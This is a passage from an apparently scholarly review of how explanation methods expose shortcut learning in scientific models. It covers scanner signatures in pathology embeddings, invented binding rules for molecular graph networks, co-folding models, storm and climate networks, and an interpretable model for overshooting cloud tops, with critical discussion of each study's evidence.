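De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured this with a Robustness Index. For each image, they took the 50 images with the most similar embeddings and compared the number from the same cancer type to the number from the same medical centre. An index above 1 means cancer type has more influence than the centre. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1. On maps of the embeddings, images clustered by centre more strongly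 than by tissue or cancer type.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer models, gives further results from this study. The embeddings of nine of the ten models predicted the medical centre with 93% to 99% accuracy. Mistakes in classifying cancers tended to come from confusion with other images from the same centre. These mistakes are better evidence of a shortcut than the centre predictions, because a classifier doesn't have to use everything an embedding contains.

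The same benchmark summarises a larger comparison by Kömen and colleagues, who scored 20 foundation models between 0.463 and 0.877 on a robustness measure and found none fully robust. These scores are apparently on a different scale from the index above, where 1 is only the break-even point. Models with more training data tended to be more robust, with a correlation of 0.692. Kömen and colleagues also standardised the slides' colours and then adjusted the embeddings for differences between centres, but the two steps together did not eliminate the loss of performance across centres.

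*Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) found the same kind of clustering with a different measure, which calculates how tightly the embeddings from each centre cluster together. It reports that the results correlate with the Robustness Index. The problem was still open in July 2026, when *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* retrained ten foundation models to reduce it. That paper used the PathoROB benchmark, which covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres.

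### Removing scanner features with a sparse autoencoder

EXPOSE is meant to find the signature in the embeddings and delete it without retraining the foundation model. Witte and colleagues used images of small tissue cores from men who had their prostates removed because of cancer. The task was to predict whether the cancer would return within five years.

A laboratory had scanned 8,141 of these cores on two different scanners, A and B. This is a good design for finding a scanner's signature, because both images show the same piece of tissue and any difference between them must come from the scanning. The method works as follows:

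1. Convert the patches of each image into embeddings with a foundation model called H0-mini.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder to rewrite each embedding of 768 numbers as 3,840 features, and average these over the patches of each core.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell from the features which scanner produced the image. A large positive weight means that a feature indicates scanner B, and a large negative weight that it indicates scanner A.
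4. Set the features with the highest positive weights to zero.
5. Train a second linear classifier on the remaining features to predict relapse, using only images from scanner A.

Witte and colleagues looked at the images that activated the features most. Some scanner features responded to the empty background of the slide, which has no biological information, but most of them responded to similar tissue in both scanners' images. The features that mattered most for predicting relapse had little weight in the scanner classifier, so the information about relapse was at least partly separate from the information about the scanner.

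The researchers then tested the relapse classifier on scanner B and on four kinds of image that no part of the system had trained on. The table shows the AUC for each:

| Test images | Embeddings, no autoencoder | All 3,840 features | 256 removed | 3,500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner A | 0.682 | 0.692 | 0.694 | 0.692 |
| Scanner B | 0.686 | 0.694 | 0.698 | 0.691 |
| Core from another part of the prostate | 0.654 | 0.655 | 0.658 | 0.677 |
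| Thinner section | 0.605 | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.586 |
| Thicker section | 0.582 | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.596 |
| Staining about ten times as long | 0.617 | 0.618 | 0.620 | 0.627 |
| Average of the last four | 0.614 | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.622 |

Witte and colleagues conclude that removing the scanner features improves performance under unfamiliar conditions. But their best average on the unseen images, reached by removing 3,500 features, is only 0.008 higher than without the autoencoder, and on thinner sections the method made the predictions worse. They chose 3,500 from the numbers they tried because it gave the highest average on these same images, so some of the gain may come from having picked the best result. Removing 256 features, the best setting on the familiar scanners, left the average slightly below that of the plain embeddings.

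It is also doubtful that the gain came from removing the scanner's signature. Deleting the 3,500 features with the highest weights leaves the 340 with the lowest, including those most typical of scanner A. All four unseen sets came from the same model of scanner as scanner A, so these features may simply have suited them. Deleting 3,500 features at random would be a useful control, but the researchers tested random deletion only for its effect on how the embeddings cluster, not on the accuracy of the relapse predictions.

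The first column suggests that there was no scanner shortcut to remove. The ordinary classifier did just as well on scanner B as on scanner A. This makes sense, because all its training images came from scanner A, so the scanner could not have predicted relapse. The larger losses came from section thickness and staining time, which the scanner classifier could not have learned about.

None of the test images came from an outside hospital, so EXPOSE's effect on accuracy at a new hospital is unknown. Researchers could test EXPOSE against a real shortcut by training the relapse classifier on slides from two hospitals with different relapse rates and testing it on slides from a third.

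### Obstacles in neuroimaging and pathology

Tint, contrast and section thickness affect the whole image, so auditors have to measure how much a prediction depends on them rather than locate them. They can do this with a physical intervention test. They scan the same slides on a second scanner, or cut neighbouring sections from the same tissue and stain them for different lengths of time, then compare the model's predictions for each pair. This takes laboratory work, but it avoids the unnatural edits that can spoil a digital test.

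Tissue slides are also too large to inspect in full. Borra and colleagues note that they often contain billions of pixels. A slide of 50,000 × 50,000 pixels contains about 50,000 patches of 224 × 224 pixels, and viewing each for one second would take almost 14 hours. Auditors therefore see either a reduced overview, which loses fine texture, or the few patches the software ranked highest. A signature that adds a little to every patch's score won't affect that ranking.

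Preprocessing can add artifacts that don't exist in the original data. Auditors need both the raw and the processed brain scans, because the edge that skull-stripping adds doesn't appear in the raw scans, and the processed scans alone don't show how much of the outline is anatomy. They also need the name and version of every program that processed the images. Running the audit with and without each step, as Tinauer and colleagues did, shows which steps the accuracy depends on.

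The hardest problem is that the patients themselves differ between hospitals. If one hospital treats more aggressive cancers, its slides will contain more abnormal cells, and some of the features that predict the hospital will be valid signs of disease. Deleting every feature that predicts the hospital would make the model worse at its task. Auditors can isolate the scanner's effect by scanning the same slides on different machines, and the effects of cutting and staining by comparing neighbouring sections of the same tissue that were prepared differently. They can't isolate the effect of surgical technique this way, because a tumour can be removed only once. They can only compare patients with similar disease at different hospitals and check the model's accuracy within each hospital.

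## Molecules: binding, screening and reaction models

Many drugs work by binding to a protein and changing what it does. A small molecule that binds to a protein is called a ligand. Laboratories can test only a tiny share of all possible molecules, so chemists train models to predict from a molecule's structure whether it will bind, then test the molecules with the highest scores. This is called virtual screening.

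Chemists choose which molecules to make and test, often by varying one that already works, so the molecules in the training data are not a random sample. If a laboratory makes hundreds of variants of one active molecule, any fragment they share will predict binding, even if it never touches the protein.

The inactive examples can add another bias. Many datasets fill this class with decoys, which are molecules that software selects by a rule and that may never have been tested. DUD-E, a widely used collection, contains decoys that resemble the known ligands in simple properties such as weight but differ from them in structure. A model can then get a high score by learning how the decoys were chosen instead of what makes a molecule bind.

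The identity of the chemist who made a molecule can be a clue to its activity. Blevins and Quigley (2025), in *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, trained a classifier on data from the public database ChEMBL to predict which of 1,815 prolific authors had published a molecule. The correct author was among its top five predictions for 60% of the test molecules. A second model, given only the protein's name and the first model's author probabilities, predicted activity with an AUC of 0.652. A model given the protein and the molecule's structure did hardly better, at 0.656.

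Blevins and Quigley conclude that models can predict activity largely by guessing what the chemist was trying to do. This conclusion may be too strong, because the first model calculates the author probabilities from the molecule's structure. The researchers recovered structural features from these probabilities with a median AUC of about 0.9, so the second model may have used ordinary chemical information contained in the probabilities. Testing models on authors absent from the training data, as Blevins and Quigley recommend for future benchmarks, would be more convincing.

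### Sixteen invented binding rules

If an attribution highlights an unexpected part of a molecule, the model may be wrong, the explanation may be wrong, or the protein may really bind that part. McCloskey and colleagues ruled out the last possibility by inventing the binding rules. They wrote 16 rules from ten functional groups, which are small arrangements of atoms such as a phenyl ring (six carbon atoms), an ether (an oxygen between two carbons) or a primary amine (a nitrogen with two hydrogens). Under the rule "fluoride and carbonyl", for example, a molecule counted as binding if it contained both groups.

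The researchers used real molecules from ZINC, a public database. For a rule about groups A and B, they took 1,200 molecules with both groups, 1,200 with only A, 1,200 with only B and 1,200 with neither. A rule with three groups has eight such combinations, so it needed 9,600 molecules. This balancing prevents one group in the rule from predicting another. They held back about 10% of the molecules for testing.

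The researchers trained two kinds of graph network, which represent a molecule as atoms and the connections between them, and explained the predictions with Integrated Gradients. The baseline was an empty molecule with all features set to zero. To make the networks' predictions for this baseline neutral, they added it to the training data, labelled as binding half of the time. They divided the attribution of each pair of atoms equally between the two atoms, which gave one score per atom.

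To compare these scores with the rule, they introduced the attribution AUC. For a required group, it is the probability that a randomly chosen atom in the group has a higher score than a randomly chosen atom outside it. Suppose the two atoms of a required group score 0.4 and 0.1, and the three other atoms score 0.3, 0.2 and 0. The first atom scores higher than all three atoms outside the group and the second scores higher than one, so the attribution AUC is 4/6, or 0.67. For a forbidden group, the researchers reversed the signs first, since its atoms should count against binding. If a rule could be satisfied in several ways, they used the one that gave the highest attribution AUC.

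These are the results for six of the rules:

| Rule | Model AUC: graph convolution | Model AUC: message passing | Attribution AUC: graph convolution | Attribution AUC: message passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naphthalene | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Phenyl | 0.995 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Fluoride and alcohol and no alkene | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.9 |
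| Primary amine and ether and phenyl | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Unbranched alkane and no ether and primary amine and carbonyl | 0.996 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

The networks classified the test molecules almost perfectly, but for many rules with more than one group, the attributions fell partly on the wrong atoms.

### Telling a bad explanation from a bad model

A low attribution AUC could mean that the network had learned the rule but Integrated Gradients had explained it badly. To check, McCloskey and colleagues changed the atoms that had high scores but were not part of the rule. If the network had learned the rule, these changes should not affect its prediction as long as the molecule still satisfied the rule.

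One molecule satisfied the rule "primary amine and ether and phenyl", and the network gave it a binding probability of 0.97. The attribution was misplaced on several ring atoms. The researchers altered those atoms and inserted a carbon between them and the amine. The new molecule still satisfied the rule, but its predicted binding probability was only 0.20. For a different rule, they changed a carbon–oxygen double bond in another molecule to a single bond. The probability fell from 0.97 to 0.018, although the molecule still satisfied that rule. They found at least one such change for every rule without a high attribution AUC.

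So the networks had not learned these rules, even though their test scores suggested that they had. The changes are weaker evidence that the attributions were accurate. The researchers looked for successful changes by hand, and they don't report control changes to low-scoring atoms, which might have disrupted the network's predictions just as much. In the first example, they also changed two things at once, so we can't tell which mattered.

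They then applied the method to DUD-E molecules for ADRB2, a receptor that common asthma drugs act on. One hypothesis is that a molecule binds to ADRB2 only if it has a benzene ring and a two-carbon chain attached to a charged nitrogen. The researchers relabelled the molecules according to this hypothesis, which gave 934 positives and 14,290 negatives, and trained a network on the new labels. Its AUC was 1.0, but its attribution AUC was 0.11, far below the 0.5 expected from random scores.

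The charged nitrogen was the only part that the attributions consistently highlighted, which could explain the attribution AUC of 0.11. The pattern has nine atoms, and the AUC would be 1/9 if the nitrogen ranked first and the other eight ranked below every atom outside the pattern. When the researchers changed a molecule so that it no longer fitted the pattern, its score fell only from 0.999 to 0.995.

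The result shows that a network can reach a perfect score on this collection without learning the pattern. These labels were also invented, so it doesn't show that a network trained on real ADRB2 measurements would make the same mistake. Auditors with a hypothesis about binding can run the same test on their own data. If the network fails, its explanations are a poor guide to the real mechanism, but passing doesn't show that the hypothesis is true.

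### Missed fragments and correlated fragments

Integrated Gradients doesn't work for models without gradients, such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Sundar and Colwell (2020), in *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening*, used a method that needs only the model's outputs. The input to their models is a fingerprint, 2,048 bits that record which small fragments a molecule contains. For each prediction, the method looks for a subset of these bits that keeps the score within about 0.01 of the original when all the other bits are set to zero. It then counts how many of the fragments corresponding to those bits include each atom.

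The researchers invented four rules, each requiring three fragments, and collected 600 active and 600 inactive molecules for each rule. Logistic regression and random forests reached high AUCs, but their attributions often differed from the rule. Logistic regression more often missed required atoms, and random forests more often highlighted irrelevant ones.

One rule required a benzene ring, a hydroxyl group and an alkyne, which is a pair of carbons joined by a triple bond. Benzene was not among the 20 features that correlated most strongly with activity. This can happen when a required fragment is also common in inactive molecules. Suppose 70% of the inactive molecules contain benzene but only 2% contain an alkyne. A model that uses only the alkyne would classify every active molecule and 98% of the inactive ones correctly, so also using the benzene would improve its accuracy very little.

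Sundar and Colwell therefore added fragment-matched decoys, inactive molecules that contain some but not all of the required fragments. The inactive set now included 150 ordinary molecules and further groups of 150 with two of the three fragments, so an alkyne alone no longer distinguished active from inactive molecules. The models missed fewer required atoms, although the paper doesn't give the numbers, and their overall attribution scores improved.

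The decoys did not eliminate the false positives. For the same rule, the attributions also included ethers, which the rule doesn't mention. Ethers often connect alkynes to benzene rings or alcohols in these molecules, so they correlate with activity. The balancing by McCloskey and colleagues was not enough because it covered only the groups named in the rule, not the fragments that tend to accompany them.

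The attribution to the ether would mislead a chemist who wants to know what causes binding, but it gives an auditor looking for shortcuts the right answer. Sundar and Colwell used the misplaced attributions to design molecules that the models misclassified, so the models apparently did rely on the highlighted fragments.

The researchers compared the correlations in their dataset with those in 4 million random ZINC molecules to separate the rule from such accompanying fragments. After this correction, the three strongest correlations were between the three required fragments. The correction might work less well on real data, where active molecules often come from a few chemical families and share many fragments for historical reasons.

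On real activity data from ChEMBL, logistic regression and random forests differed as much over which atoms were important as they had on the invented rules. Sundar and Colwell argue that if two accurate models differ in this way, at least one must be wrong. But if binding requires several fragments, each model might rely on a different one, and both would be partly right.

### Does the network use the protein?

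Some models predict affinity, the strength of binding, from a three-dimensional structure of the protein with the ligand in place. Cho, Lee and Choi (2020), in *InteractionNet*, explained such a network with LRP and concluded that it had learned real interactions between the protein and the ligand. Mastropietro, Pasculli and Bajorath (2023), in *Learning characteristics of graph neural networks predicting protein–ligand affinities*, found that six other networks largely memorised ligands, though not proteins, and that some relied more on interactions when they predicted high affinities.

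The graphs in this study have three kinds of edge: within the protein, within the ligand and between the two. The researchers used two explanation methods to find the 25 edges that mattered most for each prediction. EdgeSHAPer estimates Shapley values for the edges, and GNNExplainer searches for a small part of the graph that preserves the prediction. In five of the networks, ligand edges made up between 51% and 71% of the top 25 on average. The article's supplementary table also gives the share of interaction edges at each level of affinity, here for three of the networks:

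| Network | Method | Low affinity | Medium affinity | High affinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GC-GNN | EdgeSHAPer | 33.7% | 45.4% | 51.6% |
| GC-GNN | GNNExplainer | 40.8% | 53.2% | 58.2% |
| GCN | EdgeSHAPer | 20.2% | 27.0% | 22.4% |
| GCN | GNNExplainer | 25.2% | 45.8% | 53.2% |
| GIN | EdgeSHAPer | 16.8% | 26.8% | 30.0% |
| GIN | GNNExplainer | 24.1% | 25.4% | 22.2% |

GC-GNN is the only one of the six networks for which both methods show a steady rise. For GCN and GIN, the result depends on the method. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025), a benchmark of explanation methods for chemical graphs, also gives some reason to doubt EdgeSHAPer. Its average scores for edge explanations were 0.34 to 0.39 on three networks, while the best combination of network and method reached 0.71.

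The shares are also hard to interpret without knowing how many edges of each kind the graphs contain. If 70% of all edges are in the ligand, 25 edges picked at random would also be about 70% ligand edges. The prediction errors are perhaps more informative. They were between 0.5 and 0.9 for medium affinities but about 1.5 to 1.7 for low and high ones, as one would expect if the networks often predicted values near the middle. A direct test would be to replace the protein with one that the ligand doesn't bind. A network that relies on the ligand alone would predict nearly the same affinity.

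### Reaction prediction and the training examples behind it

Other models predict the product of a chemical reaction. The Molecular Transformer takes the starting materials as text and outputs the product in the same form. In *Quantitative interpretation explains machine learning models for chemical reaction prediction*, Kovács, McCorkindale and Lee (2021) used Integrated Gradients to explain the difference in probability it assigned to two plausible products. They also searched for the training reactions whose internal representations were most similar to that of the reaction in question.

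The second method helped to explain a failure. The model could not predict a Diels–Alder reaction, a common way of forming a ring of six atoms. The most similar training reaction was an erroneous entry, and the next two were reactions of a different type. The researchers then searched the whole database, which comes from US patents, and found only seven Diels–Alder reactions. (Similarity alone doesn't show that a training example influenced the prediction, but here the search for causes in the data led to a plausible one.)

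The first method uncovered a shortcut in the model's predictions for Friedel–Crafts acylation, a reaction in which a new group attaches to a benzene ring at a position determined by a group already on the ring. Fluorine directs the new group to the opposite side, called the para position. The model predicted this correctly, but the fluorine received little attribution and the reagent received much more. The reagent indicates the type of reaction but not where the new group will go. When Kovács and colleagues replaced the fluorine with groups that direct to the neighbouring meta position, the model still predicted para.

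The model favors para products because 98% of these reactions in its training data are para. The researchers confirmed this by training it on artificial datasets and testing it on equal numbers of para and meta reactions. When the training set was also balanced, the model predicted both products about equally often. With 100 para reactions for every meta one, it never learned to predict meta.

Random test sets had hidden such weaknesses because many test reactions closely resembled reactions in the training data. The model's accuracy was 90.4% on the original split, 80.9% when the researchers excluded test reactions whose products were similar to those in the training data, and 74.6% with a stricter limit on similarity. A graph-based model's accuracy fell about as much. Part of the drop may reflect a harder test, so it doesn't measure how much the model relied on shortcuts.

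### Co-folding models and altered binding sites

Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 predict the structure of a protein and its ligand together. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* reports that their performance correlates strongly with how similar a case is to their training data.

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested four of these models by altering the protein, without using an explanation method. They started with CDK2, a protein that binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP. They replaced the 11 amino acids that touch the ATP, first with glycine, which has almost no side chain, then with bulky phenylalanine, and then with amino acids that have opposite properties. The models still mostly placed the ATP in or near its original position, sometimes with overlapping atoms.

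To check what should have happened, the researchers simulated the physical motion of the molecules:

| Binding site of CDK2 | Probability that ATP is bound in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.61 |
| Glycine | 0.42 |
| Phenylalanine | 0.00 |
| Opposite properties | 0.00 |

Leaving the ATP in place was therefore defensible for the glycine version but not for the other two. Without the simulation, all three would have looked like equally clear failures.

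The researchers then made the same three kinds of change to 285 protein–ligand complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. Under each change, more than half of the ligands it had placed correctly in the original proteins stayed in place. Masters and colleagues suggest that this is because the models receive information about related proteins as input. The search for these proteins probably returns the same ones after a few amino acids change, so much of the input stays the same.

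A co-folding model always has to place the ligand somewhere, so placing it in the original pocket doesn't quite amount to predicting that it binds. However, the models' confidence scores were not a reliable warning of these placements. Among the altered complexes with confidence scores above 80, AlphaFold 3 left 42% to 52% of the ligands in their original position.

Co-folding models may still learn some physics, despite these failures. In *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, Hasyim (2026) studied the range of shapes that a newer model, Boltz-2, can produce for the same molecules. A shape with a probability of one in a million would take about a million ordinary runs to find, so Hasyim steered the model towards rare shapes and corrected the probabilities afterwards. The model's shape changes were physically reasonable, but it favoured shapes close to the crystal structures in its training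 data. The study covers only structures, not Boltz-2's affinity predictions.

### Obstacles in chemistry

Correlated fragments are hard to separate because an auditor can't just erase part of a molecule. If an ether connects two rings, removing it either splits the molecule or joins the rings directly. McCloskey and colleagues warn that deleting an atom can also produce a chemically impossible molecule, which makes the test unreliable, as an unnatural edit does with images. A chemist therefore has to check every edit, including the controls.

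Real data also lack a known mechanism to score an attribution against. Activity cliffs are a partial substitute. These are pairs of molecules that share a core and differ only in a small part, yet have very different potencies, so an explanation of the difference in potency should highlight that part. *Structure-Aware Compound-Protein Affinity Prediction via Graph Neural Networks with Group Lasso Regularization* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used pairs with at least a tenfold difference in potency to evaluate explanations for six protein kinases. The pairs can't show which atoms of the shared core are necessary for binding. They also overlap heavily, with 11,210 pairs from only 216 molecules for one kinase. The researchers assigned each pair to the training or test set by its first molecule, so the second molecule of a test pair may have been in the training data.

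A computer can quickly score an altered molecule, but testing whether the real protein still binds it requires someone to make or buy the molecule and measure it in a laboratory. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* gives an idea of the scale, with hundreds of complexes for one protein, plus three virtual screens. Fragment-matched decoys are also expensive to test one by one. Sundar and Colwell suggest using combinatorial libraries, in which chemists build many molecules by linking fragments from a fixed set. These libraries naturally include molecules with only some of the required fragments.

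Auditors who can make only a few measurements should choose molecules for which the suspected shortcut and the proposed mechanism predict different results. For the ADRB2 hypothesis, these would be molecules with the charged nitrogen but no benzene ring. If a model trained on real measurements scores them highly and laboratory tests show that they don't bind, the auditors have evidence of a shortcut without relying on any explanation method.

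## Weather, climate and plant data

An auditor of a chest X-ray model can usually ask a radiologist whether a highlighted feature is a sign of disease, but Earth scientists often have no such check because many of them train models partly to find unknown relationships. *Applications of Explainable artificial intelligence in Earth system science* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 285 papers and found that researchers use explanations both to find faults in models and to look for new physical insights. If a heatmap highlights an unexpected patch of ocean, it may be an error or a discovery. A list of valid features written before the audit can't show which it is, because the list wouldn't include a discovery.

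One way to check a model is to compare it with established physics. Huang and colleagues describe work that compared explanations for a neural network, a random forest and a model built from physical equations, all of which modeled evapotranspiration, the water that reaches the air from soil and plants. The random forest's explanations matched the physical model's less closely than the neural network's did, which suggested that the random forest was inaccurate. This comparison can catch errors, but it would also count against a model that had found something missing from the equations.

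Three other kinds of evidence are more useful. Suppose a network forecasts European heatwaves and its heatmaps highlight warm water in one part of the Atlantic.

- **A physical mechanism.** A meteorologist can probably think of a reason for almost any patch of ocean, so the reason should also predict something else. If the warm water supposedly shifts the winds, the winds should differ in the years when the water was warm.
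- **An independent dataset.** Records from other years or another kind of instrument can show whether the association is an accident of the first records.
- **A simulation with the suspected factor switched off.** Researchers can run a climate model twice, once with the warm patch and once with that water at its normal temperature. If heatwaves are equally common in both runs, the patch doesn't cause them in the simulated climate. Labe and Barnes (2021) used simulations of this type, in which either greenhouse gases or industrial aerosols stayed at 1920 levels.

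A feature can predict an outcome well without causing it, as with tidal range and moonlight. Materia, Palma García and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence for Prediction of Climate Extremes*, advise researchers to use explanations to identify sources of predictability, not causes. For a forecaster, a patch of ocean that predicts heatwaves is spurious if its association with them is unlikely to last, for instance because the climate is warming.

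### Storm models

*The Need for Ethical, Responsible, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence for Environmental Sciences* (McGovern, Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that predicts tornadoes partly from radar reflectivity, the strength of the echo from rain and hail. The researchers expected the predicted probability of a tornado to fall when they added random noise to the reflectivity image, but it stayed high even when the image was mostly noise.

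They present this as a faulty strategy. The result suggests that the network doesn't need a recognisable storm in the reflectivity image, but doesn't show what it uses instead. Another input might be enough for the prediction, or the network might produce high probabilities when given noise because its training data contained nothing similar. Swapping in the reflectivity of a harmless storm, much as Lotfinia and colleagues swapped X-rays between patients, would help distinguish these possibilities.

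The labels can also contain a spurious association. McGovern and colleagues show that reports of hail and tornadoes cluster around cities and roads, because somebody has to be there to see the hail or tornado. A model trained on such reports may predict too much hail in cities and too little in the countryside. Testing it on reports from another year wouldn't reveal this, because those reports have the same gaps.

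Radar provides an independent check. It tends to overestimate hail, but there is no obvious reason for its errors to follow roads. If the model predicts more hail than the radar shows along roads but not elsewhere, it has probably learned where people live.

The audit of GREMLIN, a convolutional network that estimates radar reflectivity from satellite images, was more reassuring. Such estimates could help in places that radar doesn't cover. GREMLIN's developers used LRP as Lapuschkin and colleagues had. They identified four main strategies behind the network's estimates of high reflectivity, and all four appeared meaningful, according to Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues (2025) in *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*.

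This evidence is weaker than it may seem. Mitchell and colleagues, who include two of GREMLIN's developers, point out that each attribution map covers only one sample and usually needs a person to interpret it, so identifying all of a complex model's strategies is very hard. A strategy that GREMLIN uses only in rare weather could easily have been missing from the maps they read. It would also be hard to notice later where GREMLIN is most useful, because those places have no radar to compare its output with.

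### Diseased leaves

*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons by interacting with their explanations* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) studies networks that detect a leaf disease in images of sugar beet. Explanations showed that one network used areas outside the leaf tissue. Plant experts marked these areas as irrelevant, and the researchers trained the network to give them little weight in its explanations.

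A network that relies on the background to detect a leaf disease would be useless in a field, where the background is soil and other leaves. This is true even if the background contains real information about the disease, which might conceivably change the material around a leaf.

Unlike climate researchers, plant scientists can repeat the experiment. They can grow more plants, infect a random half and photograph them all against the same background. If a network trained on the original photos fails on the new ones, the original background was probably a spurious feature.

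Results from one explanation method may not carry over to another. Huang and colleagues list a recommendation, based on a comparison on plant disease images, to use LIME rather than Grad-CAM or SHAP. They class the evidence for it as anecdotal, so it is at best a starting point. LIME makes many altered copies of an input and fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs for them. SHAP is a family of methods that estimate Shapley values.

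### Testing the explanation methods

Climate researchers have tested explanation methods on synthetic data with known contributions, for the same reason that McCloskey and colleagues invented binding rules for molecules. Suppose the target is

*y* = 3*x*₁ + *x*₂² − 2*x*₃,

where each *x* is the value in one grid cell. For the input (1, 2, 1), the three cells contribute 3, 4 and −2 compared with a baseline input of zeros. If a network has learned this function, a good attribution for the input should be close to these numbers.

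Mamalakis and colleagues built geoscience benchmarks with known answers. Huang and colleagues list LRP as the recommended method in two of these comparisons, one on temperature and one on atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of moist air). The alternatives included the input gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients.

Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, object that such answers are only approximate, because a network may not use the information as the researchers intended. This happened with several of the binding rules, so an attribution that differs from the known function may still describe the network accurately.

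Bommer and colleagues therefore scored explanations on properties that don't require a known answer. They used 40 runs of a climate model with the same outside influences, such as greenhouse gases, but different starting conditions. Each run gives 161 maps of annual average temperature, one for each year from 1920 to 2080. They trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network to predict the decade of a map. The task comes from Labe and Barnes, who used LRP to find that the North Atlantic, the Southern Ocean and Southeast Asia were important to their network's predictions.

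For the map of 2068, LRP and DeepSHAP (which approximates Shapley values for neural networks) gave opposite signs to parts of the North Atlantic. A climate researcher would therefore interpret the temperatures there as evidence for the decade using one method and against it using the other.

These are the five properties and the main score for each, where Φ(*x*) is the explanation of map *x*:

- **Robustness**: small noise in the map should change the explanation little. The score is the largest value of |Φ(*x*) − Φ(*x* + δ)| / |δ| over many small noise patterns δ, so lower is better.
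- **Faithfulness**: changing the cells with the highest attributions should change the prediction. The researchers replaced the top 1% of cells, then 2%, and so on up to 50%, and recorded how often the predicted decade stayed the same. Lower is better.
- **Randomisation**: this is a version of the randomisation test, with noise added to the network's weights. The score is the average rank correlation between the explanations before and after, so lower is better.
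- **Complexity**: a few cells should have most of the attribution. The score is the Gini index, a measure of inequality, so higher is better.
- **Localisation**: the cells with the highest attributions should lie in a region chosen in advance, here the North Atlantic. The score is the share that do, so higher is better.

To put these on one scale, Bommer and colleagues compared each score *q* with the score *q*ᵣ of a random explanation:

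skill = 1 − *q*/*q*ᵣ if a perfect score is 0

skill = (*q* − *q*ᵣ)/(1 − *q*ᵣ) if a perfect score is 1

For example, if the predicted decade stays the same in 80% of cases with a random explanation and in 40% with a particular method, the method's skill for faithfulness is 1 − 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. A method no better than random has a skill of 0.

The methods fall into two groups. Sensitivity methods estimate how the output would change if a cell changed. They include the gradient, SmoothGrad, NoiseGrad (which averages over noisy copies of the network) and FusionGrad (which adds noise to both the network and the input). Contribution methods also account for the cell's value. They include Integrated Gradients, LRP, DeepSHAP and input × gradient, which multiplies the gradient by the input.

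| Property | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | All methods similar, 0.85 to 0.93 | Lower and more varied; LRP with different rules for different layers did best |
| Faithfulness | Input × gradient, Integrated Gradients and basic LRP did best, with at most 0.6 | Contribution methods did best, except DeepSHAP and LRP with mixed rules |
| Randomisation | Sensitivity methods did best; LRP with positive contributions only did worst | Sensitivity methods did best |
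| Complexity | Contribution methods slightly better; none above 0.47 | Contribution methods slightly better, except LRP with positive contributions only |
| Localisation | LRP with positive contributions only did best, but none exceeded 0.33 | FusionGrad did best, but none exceeded 0.33 |

For the fully connected network, Bommer and colleagues would choose basic LRP, perhaps together with SmoothGrad. The combination makes sense because contribution methods can miss some of the network's sensitivities in climate data. Researchers usually standardise temperatures so that a cell's long-term average becomes 0. As in the black-ink problem, input × gradient then gives no attribution to a cell at its average temperature, however sensitive the network is to that cell.

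An auditor should probably give most weight to faithfulness and randomisation. A concise explanation is easier to read, but if a network recognises the decade mainly from the planet's average warming, an accurate map will be spread out. Localisation is even less suitable for an audit, for the same reason as the pointing game. The choice of region is also partly circular here, because LRP had helped to identify the North Atlantic as important. Bommer and colleagues suggest that the low scores may mean they chose the wrong region.

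None of the five scores measures whether a method finds a spurious feature. Measuring this would require networks with known shortcuts, like those of Adebayo and colleagues.

### Building a model that people can read

Researchers can build a model simple enough to inspect directly instead of explaining a complex network. Mitchell and colleagues did this for overshooting tops, which are domes of cloud that a strong updraft pushes above the flat top of a thunderstorm. These domes are associated with hail, tornadoes and other severe weather.

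The researchers used an explainable boosting machine. It calculates a score for each pixel by adding up separate functions of the inputs:

score = β₀ + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant, each *f*ᵢ depends on one input and each *f*ᵢⱼ on two. The functions work like lookup tables, so anyone can plot them and see what the model does for every value. Suppose β₀ is −3 and a pixel gets 1 for its brightness, 1.5 for its texture and 1 for its temperature, and the pairs add nothing. The score is 0.5, which converts to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)) = 62%. The model reports an overshooting top if the probability is at least 50%.

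The model's only three inputs are the brightness of the cloud, its temperature in infrared images, and its texture, which measures the contrast between neighbouring pixels in places colder than 250 K (−23 °C). The researchers trained it on satellite images from the summers of 2021 and 2022, adjusted it with images from 2023 and tested it on images from 2024.

In the plot for brightness, bright pixels got high scores, as expected for overshooting tops, which are usually bright, but the scores also spiked unexpectedly among dark pixels. The researchers looked up these dark pixels in the training images and found small, low clouds and other dark areas. They had first thought that the model had learned to recognise the shadows that overshooting tops cast, which would have been a valid clue. Because these brightness values never occurred in the high cloud around an overshooting top, the researchers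 flattened the spike.

Another function looked just as odd but turned out to be useful. It raised the score of pixels that were both dark and strongly textured. The researchers had to check the images to tell whether these pixels were shadows. They were, unlike those of the previous function, so the researchers kept this function. A similar function for dark, cold pixels helped the model find overshooting tops on 17 June 2024, when they were largely in shadow.

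The researchers also changed the texture function so that slight texture counted against an overshooting top and strong texture counted more in favour of one. These are the results on the test images:

| | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (pixels) | 14,959 | 30,755 |
| False alarms (pixels) | 13,891 | 32,424 |
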